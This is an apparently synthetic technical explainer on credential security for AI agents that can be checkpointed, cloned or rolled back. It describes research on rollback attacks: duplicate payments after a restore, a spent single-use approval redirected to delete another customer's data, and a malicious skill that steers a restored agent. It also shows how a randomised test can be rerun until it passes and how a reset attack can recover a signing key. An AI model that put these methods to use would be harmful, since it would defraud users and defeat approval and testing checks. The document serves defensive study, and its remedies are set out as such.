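# Identity and Credential Security for AI Agents That Can Be Checkpointed, Copied or Rolled Back

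## How agents are saved, restored and copied, and what happens to their credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a payment, and other software carries them out. A crash near the end of a long task would waste all the earlier steps, so developers have agents save their state as they go. A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a saved record of some or all of that state. An operator can restart the agent from it after a crash, return to it after a mistake, or start several agents from it to try different approaches.

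Agents also hold credentials, meaning anything they use to obtain access, such as passwords, API keys, tokens, certificates and private keys. Checkpoints record the files, memory and conversation logs where credentials are stored. A restored agent may therefore start with an approval it has already used, and a copied agent may start with a key that another agent is using. Restoring an agent does not roll back the records kept by the services it accesses.

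Checkpoints are now common in agent software. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the checkpoint mechanisms of twelve systems and cites a 2026 survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action. The agent vendor Kore.ai commissioned that survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

### One agent and its four credentials

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. It runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and works in a project folder there. The agent uses four credentials. The first is an API key, a long secret string that identifies the company to the payment service. It is stored in the project folder in a file named `.env`, a common place for such settings. The second is a session token, which the accounting system issued when the agent logged in that morning and which exists only in the memory of the running process. The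 third is a private key that the agent uses to sign payment orders, stored in a `.pem` file in the project folder. The fourth is a manager's approval for a single payment of invoice 118, stored as an entry in the agent's workflow record that marks the invoice as approved but not yet paid.

The manager approves the payment at 10:00, the software takes a checkpoint at 10:01, and the agent pays at 10:02. At 10:30 an operator notices that the agent has garbled the ledger and restarts it from the 10:01 checkpoint. This is a restore, or rollback, and it discards everything the agent's state recorded after 10:01, including its record of the payment.

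If the operator had started two agents from that checkpoint, or had left the first one running beside a new one, the extra agent would be a clone. Each running agent is an instance, as distinct from the model and code that all the copies share. A branch, or fork, is one of several continuations from a common checkpoint, whether they run side by side or one after the other. The morning with the garbled ledger is one branch, and the morning after the restore is another. Replay means rerunning the steps that followed a checkpoint. It rarely reproduces the first run exactly, because language models pick their words by random sampling and outside services may answer differently the second time.

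### Tokens, signatures and nonces

The API key and the session token are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The service checks only that the string it receives matches its records. A service accepts a key-bound token only with proof that the sender also holds a particular private key. A thief cannot use a copied key-bound token without that key, but can use it just as the owner can after copying both.

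The proof is usually a digital signature. The holder of a private key computes a short value from the key and a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. Producing a valid signature for a new message is not feasible without the private key. A challenge-response protocol uses this to show that the key is present now. The verifier sends a fresh random value, called the challenge, and the prover signs it and returns the signature. A recorded signature fails because it was made for an earlier challenge.

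The random value in that exchange is a nonce, a value that must be used only once. Provers also need nonces, because several common signature schemes use a secret random number in every signature. If a restore causes the same number to be used for two different messages, the two signatures can reveal the private key.

The manager's approval is a single-use token, so the software should refuse it after it has authorised one action. The token itself does not change when the agent uses it. Someone has to keep a record that it was used, and a restore may erase that record or leave it intact, depending on who keeps it.

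### Three recovery boundaries

Every checkpoint has a recovery boundary, which separates the state it restores from the state it leaves unchanged. Wu and colleagues sorted existing systems into three groups, according to whether this boundary encloses the agent framework's own records, the project's files, or a whole operating system or virtual machine.

LangGraph, a library from LangChain, saves only the framework's own state. It represents an agent's work as a graph whose nodes call a model, call a tool or wait for a person. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, after every round of nodes the library saves a checkpoint containing the messages and results so far and the nodes due to run next. The invoice agent's checkpoints would therefore include its approval but not its API key, session token or signing key, unless a developer's code copies one of them into the graph's state. By default,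 each checkpoint contains the full value of every field, so a key that enters the state at the third step reappears in each later checkpoint until some step overwrites it. LangGraph sets no default limit on how many checkpoints it keeps, and encrypting them is optional.

On replay, LangGraph skips the nodes before the chosen checkpoint and reuses their saved results. It runs the later nodes again, including model calls, API requests and prompts for human approval. If the operator replays from the 9:59 checkpoint, the manager gets a new approval prompt. If the operator replays from the 10:01 checkpoint, LangGraph reuses the saved approval and runs the payment step without prompting the manager again. Wu and colleagues built one of their attacks, a double payment, on a LangGraph checkpoint saved after approval but before payment.

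Other toolkits let developers copy framework state with one function call. In Strands Agents' *Snapshots*, the standard preset saves the conversation, a store of named values and the state of any pending request for human approval, all as plain structured text that the developer may keep anywhere. Loading that text into a newly created agent produces a clone. A restore changes only the fields in the snapshot, so an agent can end up with an old conversation alongside newer values in other fields.

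Coding agents mostly checkpoint workspace files. Cline, which runs inside a programmer's editor, keeps a shadow Git repository, a version history separate from the project's own. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, the feature is on by default and saves all the project's files after each edit or command, including files that the project's own Git history does not track. Programmers usually tell Git to ignore `.env` because it contains secrets. If Cline's description is accurate, the invoice agent's API key would be copied into the shadow repository even though it never enters the project's own. Cline documents no exception for secret files, though the code may contain one. An operator can restore the files, the conversation, or both, so keys in the files and approvals in the conversation can date from different times.

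Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, saves less. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, checkpoints have been off by default since the second version of the feature. Hermes does not snapshot the user's entire home directory, where many programs keep their keys, and it skips files larger than 10 MB. *Checkpoint Manager*, a mirrored copy of the source code that may lag behind the current release, includes a default exclusion list. Its "Secrets" group covers `.env` and its variants, but no pattern in the list matches `.pem` or other key files. With these exclusions, a snapshot would include the invoice agent's signing key but not its API key.

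An ordinary rollback in Hermes also doesn't restore everything Hermes captured. It rewrites only files whose current contents match what Hermes last wrote, and skips those that the user has edited since or that Hermes never touched. It usually undoes the last turn of the conversation as well. If an administrator has replaced the signing key by hand, the new key normally stays in place after the rollback. Hermes restores the old key if the operator asks for a full restore, or if it has no record of its own writes to compare against. The old key also remains in the snapshot store, where anyone with read access to the store can obtain it.

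A coding agent may save more than files and conversation. According to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, a checkpoint also stores the tool call that was about to run, and a restore offers the user that call again. TanStack's *What a Snapshot Stores* describes a design meant to exclude credentials. The default policy omits every file whose name begins with `.env`. Before storing any content, the software also searches it for secret values that the software itself has looked up, and overwrites them with zero bytes. A key that the agent generated for itself would presumably still be stored, since the software would not have a value to search for.

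The broadest snapshots save the whole machine. E2B rents out sandboxes, which are isolated cloud machines where agents run programs. Its snapshots save a sandbox's files and memory, including running processes. The original sandbox keeps running afterwards, and one snapshot can start many new sandboxes. Snapshots have no expiry date by default and, according to E2B's *Create snapshot*, outlast the sandbox they came from. If the invoice agent runs entirely inside such a sandbox, the snapshot contains all four of its credentials. If LangGraph's encryption key is also in that machine's environment settings, the snapshot contains both the encrypted checkpoints and the key to decrypt them.

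Taking the snapshot drops the sandbox's open network connections, but this does little to protect the session token, because the token is a string in memory and a clone can open a new connection and present it. Leaving memory out of the snapshot is more effective. With E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots*, the sandbox reboots from its disk when it resumes, so the token disappears with the process that held it, although the `.env` and `.pem` files remain. E2B also suggests using snapshots to share an environment, so that one person sets it up and others start from that exact state. If that person logged in to a service before taking the snapshot, the others may start logged in as that person.

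| Credential and where it sits | LangGraph | Cline | Hermes | E2B, files and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key in `.env` | Only if code copies it into the state | Yes, as documented | No, by default | Yes |
| Session token in process memory | Only if code copies it into the state | Only if written to a project file | Only if written to a project file | Yes |
| Signing key in a `.pem` file | Only if code copies it into the state | Yes, as documented | Yes, in the mirrored code | Yes |
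| Approval in the workflow record | Yes | In the conversation, restored separately | Not in the file snapshot | Only if the framework runs inside the sandbox |

The condition in the table's last cell matters because many developers run the agent framework on one machine and have it send commands to a sandbox on another. A snapshot of the sandbox then contains the files and logins the agent created there, but not the approval.

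In real products, a rollback can restore some kinds of state and leave others unchanged. A rollback in Replit, an online programming service, restores project files, configuration and the agent's conversation together. It restores the development database only if the user ticks a box, and it never changes the production database. When new work begins after a rollback, Replit moves the abandoned checkpoints to an alternate branch of the history.

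No boundary reaches the bank. Wu and colleagues make this exact with a simple model. They treat the agent as a set of components, each with its own sequence of states, and a checkpoint as the recorded states of some subset K of them. After a restore at time t, the system consists of

(the components in K at their checkpoint values, the other components at whatever values they now have, the outside world W at time t).

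Even when K contains every component, restoring it leaves W at its current value. After the invoice agent is restored at 10:30, its workflow record is from 10:01 but the bank account is in its 10:30 state, a combination that never existed in the original run.

### Four situations

The risks depend on who has the checkpoint and what they do with it. Four situations cover most cases, and a defence that works in one may not help in another.

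1. An outsider reads a snapshot. No agent needs to run. The outsider takes the API key, the session token and the signing key out of the file and uses them from another machine, for as long as the services go on accepting them.

2. Someone rolls one agent back. Nothing has leaked and only one agent is running, but its state no longer records recent events. The approval for invoice 118 looks unspent, and an API key that the company has since replaced may return. The person who performs the restore may be acting in good faith. In the threat model of Wu and colleagues the attacker never touches a checkpoint: a malicious tool returns an error at a chosen moment, and the user or the framework then restores the agent in the normal way.

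3. Two copies run at once. Both answer to the same name and hold the same keys and the same approval. Each may follow its instructions perfectly while the two together pay the invoice twice. Afterwards the payment service's log shows two requests under one key, with nothing in the key to tell the senders apart.

4. Someone replays an agent with the same random numbers and different inputs. This is a reset attack. A snapshot of memory can include the internal state of the random number generator, so a restore can bring back the very numbers the agent was about to use. The attacker sends one challenge and records the answer, then restores the agent and sends a different challenge. The signing key never leaves the agent, but the pair of answers may be enough to compute it.

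Many organisations already run several agents on one credential, which is close to what happens when an agent is copied. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and that only 21.9% treat agents as separate identity holders. If ten agents already share a key, a service cannot detect an eleventh from the key alone.

### Why a complete copy passes every test the original passes

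If the verifier has only the messages to go on, there is no question that the original agent would answer correctly and a copy would not. To see why, let A be the original, B a copy and V the verifier, and suppose that V starts its conversation with each of them in the same state.

1. A's first message depends on its state s, its input x and its random bits r. Write it as m = f(s, x, r), where f is the program.

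2. B runs the same program f from the same state s. Its input comes from the same source, and its random bits come from the same kind of generator. Its first message therefore has the same probability distribution as A's. The two messages may well differ, but only in the way that two runs of A would differ.

3. V's reply depends on the message it received and on V's own random bits. Since the messages have the same distribution in both conversations, so do the replies, and A and B face the next round with inputs that again have the same distribution.

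4. Repeating this round by round, the whole conversation between V and A has the same distribution as the whole conversation between V and B.

5. V's verdict depends only on the conversation and V's own random bits. Hence Pr[V accepts A] = Pr[V accepts B].

V accepts the copy exactly as often as it accepts the original, however strong the cipher, so any rule that rejects more copies also rejects the original more often. Longer keys do not help, since the copy has those too. Monitoring the agent's behaviour does not help either. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so even the original lacks a stable pattern of behaviour to compare against, and the clone shares whatever pattern the original has.

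Separating A from B requires something that nobody copied and that makes one of the premises false. The verifier's memory is one candidate. A payment service that records the approval for invoice 118 as spent will refuse it the second time, whoever sends it. But the record shows only that two parties sent the same approval, and if the clone sends it first, the service will refuse the original's request.

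If agent A's private key is held inside a hardware chip, its copy B does not have all of A's state. On another machine, B cannot sign with that key unless it can still send requests to the chip. A counter kept outside the agent can help detect rollback, because restoring the agent cannot set the counter back. The restored agent's saved number is then lower than the counter's, and a verifier that checks the counter can detect the rollback.

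Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to hardware. The copy argument supports a slightly weaker claim. A server that allows one live session per agent is, like the hardware, not copied with the agent, so it can keep two clones from acting at once without any special chip. It cannot stop the second clone from existing or make sure that the right one gets the session.

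The argument also applies in full only at the moment of copying, because the two agents have different experiences afterward. If the payment service sends the original a new secret at 10:05, a clone started from the 10:01 checkpoint won't have it, and the service can tell the two apart as long as no later snapshot contains the secret. This works only if the service kept a record of the secret and the agent that received it at 10:05 was the original.

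## Used approvals and completed actions after a restore

After the 10:30 restore, the invoice agent's next step is to pay invoice 118 again, because its workflow record dates from before the first payment. Returning a program to an earlier state does not undo the messages or payments it has already sent, which distributed-systems researchers call the output commit problem.

Payment services have a standard defence against repeated requests. The client attaches a unique string, called an idempotency key, to each request, and the service stores the key with its response. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored response and moves no money. This suits a conventional program that loses its network connection and resends the request it had already prepared. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this defence and several related ones depend on the caller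 sending the same request again.

Agents often break that assumption. In an example from the paper, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference for the transfer, and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and a malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent from a checkpoint taken before the transfer. The agent sends the transfer again with a new reference, so the bank treats it as a new payment. Bob has now received $1,000, and each entry in the bank's records looks legitimate.

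### Why the second request differs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, and a component called the decoder draws one token with the help of a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with four candidate tokens, whose probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Two independent draws from that distribution agree with probability

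0.637² + 0.202² + 0.142² + 0.019² ≈ 0.47.

If a payment reference consisted of ten such tokens, two runs would write the same reference about once in 2,000 attempts. A different token also affects the ones after it, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. In a chatbot this may change only the phrasing, but other software parses an agent's text into actions, so a different token can mean a different tool call. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that looks up an order in one run and escalates the case to a human in the next.

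A model's temperature controls how much probability goes to lower-ranked tokens. If developers set it to zero, the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token, yet the output can still vary. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to rounding in the arithmetic of graphics processors (GPUs), but Hydari and Iqbal consider that explanation incomplete. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. However, a GPU that processes the same batch of requests twice will usually add in the same order both times. The order can change between runs because the batch changes. Servers process many customers' requests together and regroup them as they arrive and finish.

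*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers. When a request runs alone, the GPU splits the sum between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests run together, one processor adds all four numbers from left to right. The two results may differ in their last digits. If two tokens have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one ranks first, which may change everything the model writes afterwards.

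### What deterministic inference would change

Engineers can now remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the server. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant GPU routines in 2025 so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch. The model Qwen3-8B then gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74% with routines of this kind. Their system, CoRun, keeps the faster routines and pads each batch to a fixed size when the model is generating text. In one measurement, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 88.4 with the rewritten routines and 32.6 with CoRun.

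*LLM-42* (2026) describes another approach, in which the server enforces determinism only for the requests that need it. That would suit agents because only the model calls between the checkpoint and the payment would have to be repeatable; the checkpoint already holds the earlier text.

If a restored model wrote exactly the same request, including the same reference, the bank's duplicate check would work again. But Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only for the same prompt, random seed, model weights, sampling settings, hardware and software. A restore can easily change the prompt, since the agent may see a later clock time, an error message or a user's request to try again. A tool may also return different data, which a fixed seed does not prevent. In many agents, ordinary code generates the reference, so the model's determinism does not affect it. Someone who restores an agent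 to misuse it will also give it different instructions. Deterministic inference would therefore make accidental duplicates rarer, but a bank could not rely on it.

### Duplicate payments and reused approvals in an experiment

Zheng and colleagues call the resulting attacks semantic rollback attacks and tested two kinds. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B instead of an Anthropic model. The agent connected to a simulated bank, cloud provider and approval service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The bank rejected any transfer whose reference it had already received. The researchers placed each checkpoint after the agent had verified the task and before it took the irreversible step.

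In the duplicate-payment test, the agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of 10 trials without one. Agents sometimes repeat actions for other reasons, but the restore caused the duplicates here. With only 10 restore trials, the result is statistically compatible with a true duplicate rate as low as about 69%. The test covers only one model and one agent. A model that checked the account's recent payments before sending a transfer might pay twice less often.

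The other test concerned single-use approvals. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who asks an agent to delete the data of a customer, Alice, after a genuine privacy request. A manager approves, and the agent receives a single-use token and deletes the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment just after the approval. The agent has the token again and no record of using it, and the employee tells it to delete Bob's data instead. A server that checks only the token's signature accepts the request, because the signature is still valid. Somebody has to compare the approval log with the deletion log to discover the fraud.

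With signature-only checking, the attack succeeded in both trials. When the server kept a list of spent tokens, it refused every attempt. Two trials are too few to estimate reliably how often an agent would follow such an instruction, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to about 16%. Less evidence is needed to show that a server checking only signatures will accept a spent token, because the token is identical before and after it is spent.

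In the same paper, Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call will take effect exactly once. They list at least 45 reported problems. LangGraph users found that tools fired again when a workflow resumed, and Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding a session does not undo external effects. Much of this evidence comes from bug reports and forum posts, and several of the reports don't involve checkpoints. For example, repeated charges in the workflow tool n8n came from ordinary retries. The survey shows that repeated tool calls are a common fault across frameworks, but not that anyone has exploited a restore against a real company.

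### Execution continuity and five ways to lose it

An agent relies on facts it established earlier, such as that a file passed a scan, a manager approved an action, or a mailbox is the test mailbox. Wu and colleagues use the term "execution continuity" for the requirement that facts carried across a restore still fit together as they would in some run of the workflow without a rollback. A restore can violate this requirement by combining states that could never have existed together. It can also produce a state that is harmless in itself but permits a step that no uninterrupted run would allow, such as a second payment under one approval.

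Wu and colleagues distinguish five failures.

1. Incomplete internal state coverage: the checkpoint leaves out part of the agent system that the resumed work depends on. Suppose the framework's records show that a deployment file passed validation, but the file itself lies outside the checkpoint. After a crash, the platform rebuilds the workspace from its original template, and the agent deploys a file that nobody validated.

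2. Inconsistent checkpoint state: the checkpoint includes the necessary parts, but from different moments. The conversation may date from after a security patch passed its tests, while the program file dates from before the patch. Formally, a checkpoint is consistent if, for every event it reflects, it also reflects all the earlier events in the captured components that led to that event.

3. External state mismatch: the restored state was correct when the agent saved it, but the world has changed. An agent may restore a list of employees who are allowed to receive confidential documents, although one of them has since left the company.

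4. Unbound nondeterministic replay: a repeated step turns out differently, and an approval or test result from the first run remains usable in the second, where it no longer applies.

5. Unrecorded external effects: the agent did something outside the checkpoint's reach, and the restore erased its record of having done so. The agent may then repeat the action. It may also lose track of the result. If an agent requests a new cloud credential and crashes before recording it, the restored agent requests another one, and the first stays active with nobody managing it.

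Unbound replay also lets people retry until they get the answer they want. Suppose an agent has a defect that a randomised test catches in 90% of runs. Someone who can restore the agent and rerun the test gets at least one pass within k runs with probability 1 − 0.9^k, which is about 65% after 10 runs and 90% after 22. None of the runs is faked, and after each restore the agent's state contains no trace of the failed ones. To prevent this, the test system would have to keep the first result outside the recovery boundary or limit reruns on the same version. Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism of either kind in the systems they reviewed.

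They also built three complete attacks, each of which applies a genuine security decision to the wrong thing. In Hermes, a rollback restored project files from before the agent had removed malware, but the agent kept the passing scan result for the cleaned files. The agent then released the infected version as verified.

The researchers tested Cline with a simulated mail service that applies each command to whichever mailbox is active. The restored task history called for a forwarding rule on a disposable test mailbox. By then, the service's active mailbox was a real one, so the rule forwarded real mail.

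In the double payment on LangGraph, one workflow node both submitted the payment and fetched the receipt. The payment went through but the receipt request failed, so the node never finished and LangGraph saved no checkpoint after the payment. The payment request had no stable idempotency key, so the resumed workflow paid a second time under the same approval.

### How common the failures are, and what the counts mean

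To measure how often these failures occur, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks from two agent benchmarks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. The systems are LangGraph, Hermes, Cline, E2B and CrewAI. CrewAI coordinates several agents with different roles and saves the framework's own state. For each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for each failure. The table gives the number of affected runs out of 347 for each system.

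| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state coverage | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint state | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 28.2% |
| External state mismatch | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 11.4% |
| Unbound nondeterministic replay | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded external effects | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 2.3% |

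The recovery boundary explains much of the pattern. E2B saves a sandbox's files and memory together, so nothing inside the sandbox was missing or out of sync. Hermes and Cline save files but can restore them to a different moment from the conversation, which accounts for all the inconsistent checkpoints. No boundary prevented replays from turning out differently. Wu and colleagues caution against using the counts to rank the systems' security, because the systems create checkpoints at different points.

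These percentages don't measure how often attacks succeed. The researchers counted a state as security-relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. That definition includes much that wouldn't interest an attacker, such as a coding agent solving the same exercise differently on a second run. They also deliberately restored every run, whereas a real agent may finish most tasks without a restore. Whether a failure can do harm depends on what the application controls and who can influence it.

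A low count does not prove safety either. Most of the benchmark tasks involve local files, databases or simulated environments, so few runs had any external effect to repeat. An agent that pays invoices all day would be much more exposed than the 2.3% suggests. Cline had no external mismatches in 347 runs, but the mail-forwarding attack on Cline depends on such a mismatch. None of the benchmark tasks included a service whose active mailbox could change.

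Wu and colleagues also built an attack on each of a sample of 30 confirmed failures and checked the results by hand. All 30 attacks succeeded, which is good evidence that many of the failures are exploitable under the conditions of the test. Those conditions favour the attacker, who supplies a malicious "skill", a set of instructions that the agent loads and follows. The test did not measure how many failures an attacker could exploit with less influence over the agent, or how often attackers gain as much influence as the test gave them.

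The counts appear reliable. The researchers inspected all runs by hand and found that their automated analysis had an overall precision of 98.7% and recall of 99.9%. It did worst on unrecorded external effects, missing 10% of cases.

### Why changing the order does not help

Changing when the agent saves its progress can prevent the double payment, but it can also leave the supplier unpaid. If the agent pays first and crashes before saving a checkpoint, the restored agent has no record of the payment and pays again. If it first saves a checkpoint that marks the invoice as paid, and then crashes before paying, the restored agent skips the invoice and the supplier never gets the money.

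Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows, of which 30 made payments, 31 sent messages and 35 created or changed resources. In every run, they caused a failure between the action and the checkpoint, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. Acting first led to a repeated or missing action in 90 workflows (94%), and saving first did so in 93 (97%). Neither order therefore protects the agent when a failure falls in that gap. These rates do not predict how often agents go wrong in normal use, because every run failed at the worst possible moment.

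The gap exists because the bank and the checkpoint store are separate systems, and the agent cannot update both in a single step. An agent could save a note before paying ("about to pay invoice 118") and another afterwards. If the restored agent finds only the first note, the payment may or may not have happened, and the agent would have to check with the bank. Any complete remedy therefore needs some cooperation from the service that performs the action.

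### Stable keys and approvals for one exact action

An idempotency key provides that cooperation if it survives the restore. In the invoice example, the workflow software could create a key when the manager approves the payment at 10:00 and store it with the approval, so the 10:01 checkpoint would contain it. The payment requests at 10:02 and after the restore would both carry the key, and the bank would pay once. Two clones started from that checkpoint would also share the key, so the bank would still pay only once. A key created at 10:02, just before the payment, would be lost in the restore.

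Even a key stored with the approval fails if the operator goes back further. After a restore to 9:59, the manager approves again and the workflow creates a new key. It is safer to have ordinary code compute the key from the facts that define the payment, for example

key = H(company, "pay invoice", invoice number, instalment number),

where H is a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same short string. The key for invoice 118 is then the same in every branch. Choosing the inputs takes some care. Without the instalment number, the bank would refuse a legitimate second instalment. If the inputs include a description that the model writes, the key will probably change on every run.

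The bank must also keep the key for as long as someone might restore a snapshot taken before the payment. If it deletes keys after a month and somebody restores a two-month-old snapshot, the payment will go through again. Some services don't accept idempotency keys, so the agent's operator needs another safeguard for those.

A key doesn't stop the employee from redirecting an approval from Alice to Bob, because deleting Bob's data is a new action. The remedy is to tie the approval to the action. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) requires each approval to apply to one object, one action, one destination and one time window. If the manager's signed token contains "delete the data of customer Alice" and an expiry time, a server can compare the token with the request and refuse to use it for Bob, without keeping any record of spent tokens.

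An approval bound in this way can still work twice for the same action, because the token for invoice 118 also matches the invoice, payee and amount of the second payment. An expiry time of 10:15 would stop the agent restored at 10:30 but not one restored at 10:05, and it would also block a legitimate first payment that was late. So a payment approval needs both an exact scope and a record of use. The record has to survive restores, including a restore of the server. A user of the secrets manager HashiCorp Vault reported that single-use tokens had reappeared after someone restored its database.

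Exact references also help prevent other mistakes. The forwarding rule in the Cline attack would have gone to the right place if the request had named the test mailbox instead of relying on the active one. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in their agents' runs whose meaning depended on outside conditions, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". After a restore, "now" means a different time. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents record the actual time, object or version.

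### Effect logs and transactions

If a service does not accept idempotency keys, the agent's infrastructure can keep a log of external effects. The log must be stored outside the recovery boundary so that restoring the agent does not change it. The software that makes the agent's calls records each irreversible call before making it and records the result afterwards. After a restore, the agent or this software checks the log before acting.

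Cordon, a research prototype that sits between an agent and its tools, holds outgoing actions in a queue called an effect outbox, where each entry has a destination, a payload, an idempotency key and a status. After a crash, actions that Cordon had not yet sent stay in the queue. It resends an action it had already sent only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it passes the case on for audit or compensation, so a person sometimes has to find out what happened. Chen and colleagues accept this because software cannot undo an action that has already reached an outside service.

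A log of this kind protects against a rollback only if the rollback does not also revert the log. Cordon's prototype keeps its records in files and a local database. If these are stored inside a virtual machine and an operator restores the whole machine, the log reverts along with the agent.

Cordon also checks a whole task before it releases any external action. In tests on 45 risky workflows, it stopped all 45 harmful effects, whereas rules modelled on existing defences stopped 14. But those workflows involved leaked secrets, unsafe file changes and mass deletions, and none repeated a payment after a restore. Chen and colleagues tested rollback separately on five failed tasks, three times each, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 trials. Those trials involved files, which Cordon can restore completely.

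*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated and unwanted external actions more directly. The Atomix prototype groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, which either take effect together or, as far as possible, not at all. Developers classify each tool by whether its effects are reversible. Atomix carries out reversible actions, such as a refundable booking, immediately and undoes them if a later step fails. It delays irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until the transaction has succeeded.

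In one experiment, the agent tried to send 500 emails that should have been held back because another part of the task had failed or been abandoned. Atomix sent none of them. A system that restored a checkpoint and retried sent 200, and one that tried to undo actions afterwards sent 400. These systems all delivered the 500 valid emails in a control test. Two older designs also sent no invalid emails, but they needed more hand-written code for each tool. With the email tool deliberately misclassified, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails.

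Atomix has a smaller advantage when it only has to recover from faults. With faults in 30% of tool calls, it cleanly completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks and checkpoint replay completed 16, a difference easily explained by chance. Most of the other methods completed none or almost none.

Holding back an irreversible action protects against failures before the transaction ends. In the invoice agent's case, the payment succeeded at 10:02 and the transaction would have closed normally before the operator restored the agent at 10:30 because of a garbled ledger. The restored agent would open a new transaction, and Atomix would release a second payment when that transaction succeeded, unless it had both a stable idempotency key and a surviving record of the first payment. Atomix does keep such a record, but Mohammadi and colleagues claim protection against duplicates only within a single running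 process, and they have checked the crash-safe version only with small software tests.

### Replay, fork or block

Zheng and colleagues designed ACRFence specifically for restored agents. It would sit between the agent and its tools and log the tool name, arguments and execution branch of every irreversible call. It would gather more context through operating-system monitoring, so developers would not have to change the agent framework. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. This model would have to distinguish details that vary from run to run, such as a timestamp or reference number, from those that show the call's purpose, such as the payee and amount.

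The comparison would have three possible outcomes. If the new call has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the logged response without contacting the service. The restored invoice agent would get the bank's 10:02 confirmation and continue. If the purpose has changed, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the earlier one and requires someone to declare a new branch, since people sometimes restore an agent to have it do something else. If the call would use a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent before it makes the call.

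ACRFence is designed to handle a case that idempotency keys alone do not, where the agent rewrites its reference and the service has no other way to recognise the repeat. Zheng and colleagues had not implemented it when they published the paper, so their experiments show that the attacks work but not how often ACRFence would stop them. They acknowledge that the comparing model may misjudge a call and that an attacker may try to deceive it.

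The model's mistakes could lead to a missed payment or a duplicate one. Suppose the company owes the same supplier $2,000 on each of invoices 118 and 119. If the model treats the invoice number as just a reference, it will classify the second payment as a repeat of the first. The agent will then receive the old confirmation and mark invoice 119 as paid, although no money has left the account. If the model instead mistakes a reworded payment description for a new purpose, it will stop a harmless retry and ask someone to approve a new branch. An operator who routinely approves such requests could pay invoice 118 twice. A fixed rule that compares the payee, amount and invoice number would avoid both errors, but developers would have to write one for every tool. ACRFence uses a language model so that they don't have to.

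## Random numbers and counters that repeat after a restore

Cryptographic software can fail after a restore because a value that should be new on every run repeats. A restored agent may pay twice for the opposite reason, because its second request differs from its first.

The two problems make each other worse. Many agents call a language model on a remote server, outside the snapshot, so the restored invoice agent may write a payment order that differs from the original. If the nonce for its signature comes from a random number generator inside the snapshot, the agent may sign both orders with the same nonce. Anyone who sees both signatures, such as the bank or a person who can read its logs, can then work out the agent's private key.

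### Where a generator keeps its state

A computer produces most of its random numbers in two steps. The kernel, the core of the operating system, records events that outsiders cannot easily predict, such as the exact timing of disk and network activity, and condenses them into a small secret state. A fixed algorithm G then computes random-looking bytes from that state and replaces the state with a new one:

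(output, sₙ₊₁) = G(sₙ).

Nobody can predict a random number generator's output without knowing its internal state, sₙ. But a machine restored to sₙ will produce the same output again unless the kernel mixes in new entropy first.

*When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2010) describes random number generation as a stack of layers, each of which may hold random bits for later use. The kernel keeps a secret state and supplies random bits to programs through `/dev/urandom`. A cryptographic library such as OpenSSL takes a seed from the kernel and runs its own generator in the program's memory. An application may also draw a random number early and store it until it is needed. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) explains that refreshing the kernel's state does not fix a library's generator, because the library keeps computing from the seed it already has.

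A full memory snapshot captures all three layers. A conversation checkpoint in LangGraph or Strands Agents captures none of them, unless a developer's code has written a random value into the agent's state. Cline and Hermes restore project files while the kernel keeps running, so the kernel's random number generator keeps advancing. Restoring an E2B filesystem-only snapshot reboots the machine, so every program starts with a new seed. Ristenpart and Yilek did not test disk-only snapshots, but they judged that their attacks would not work against them.

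Measurements of booting machines mostly support that judgement. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues, 2014) recorded 200 boots in each of four environments. On VMware and Xen, two systems for running virtual machines, the kernel's first random output was the same on every boot because no unpredictable event had yet reached the generator. Linux used that value only for an internal memory protection. By the second output, an attacker would have needed at least 2¹²⁹ guesses in every environment, far more than is feasible.

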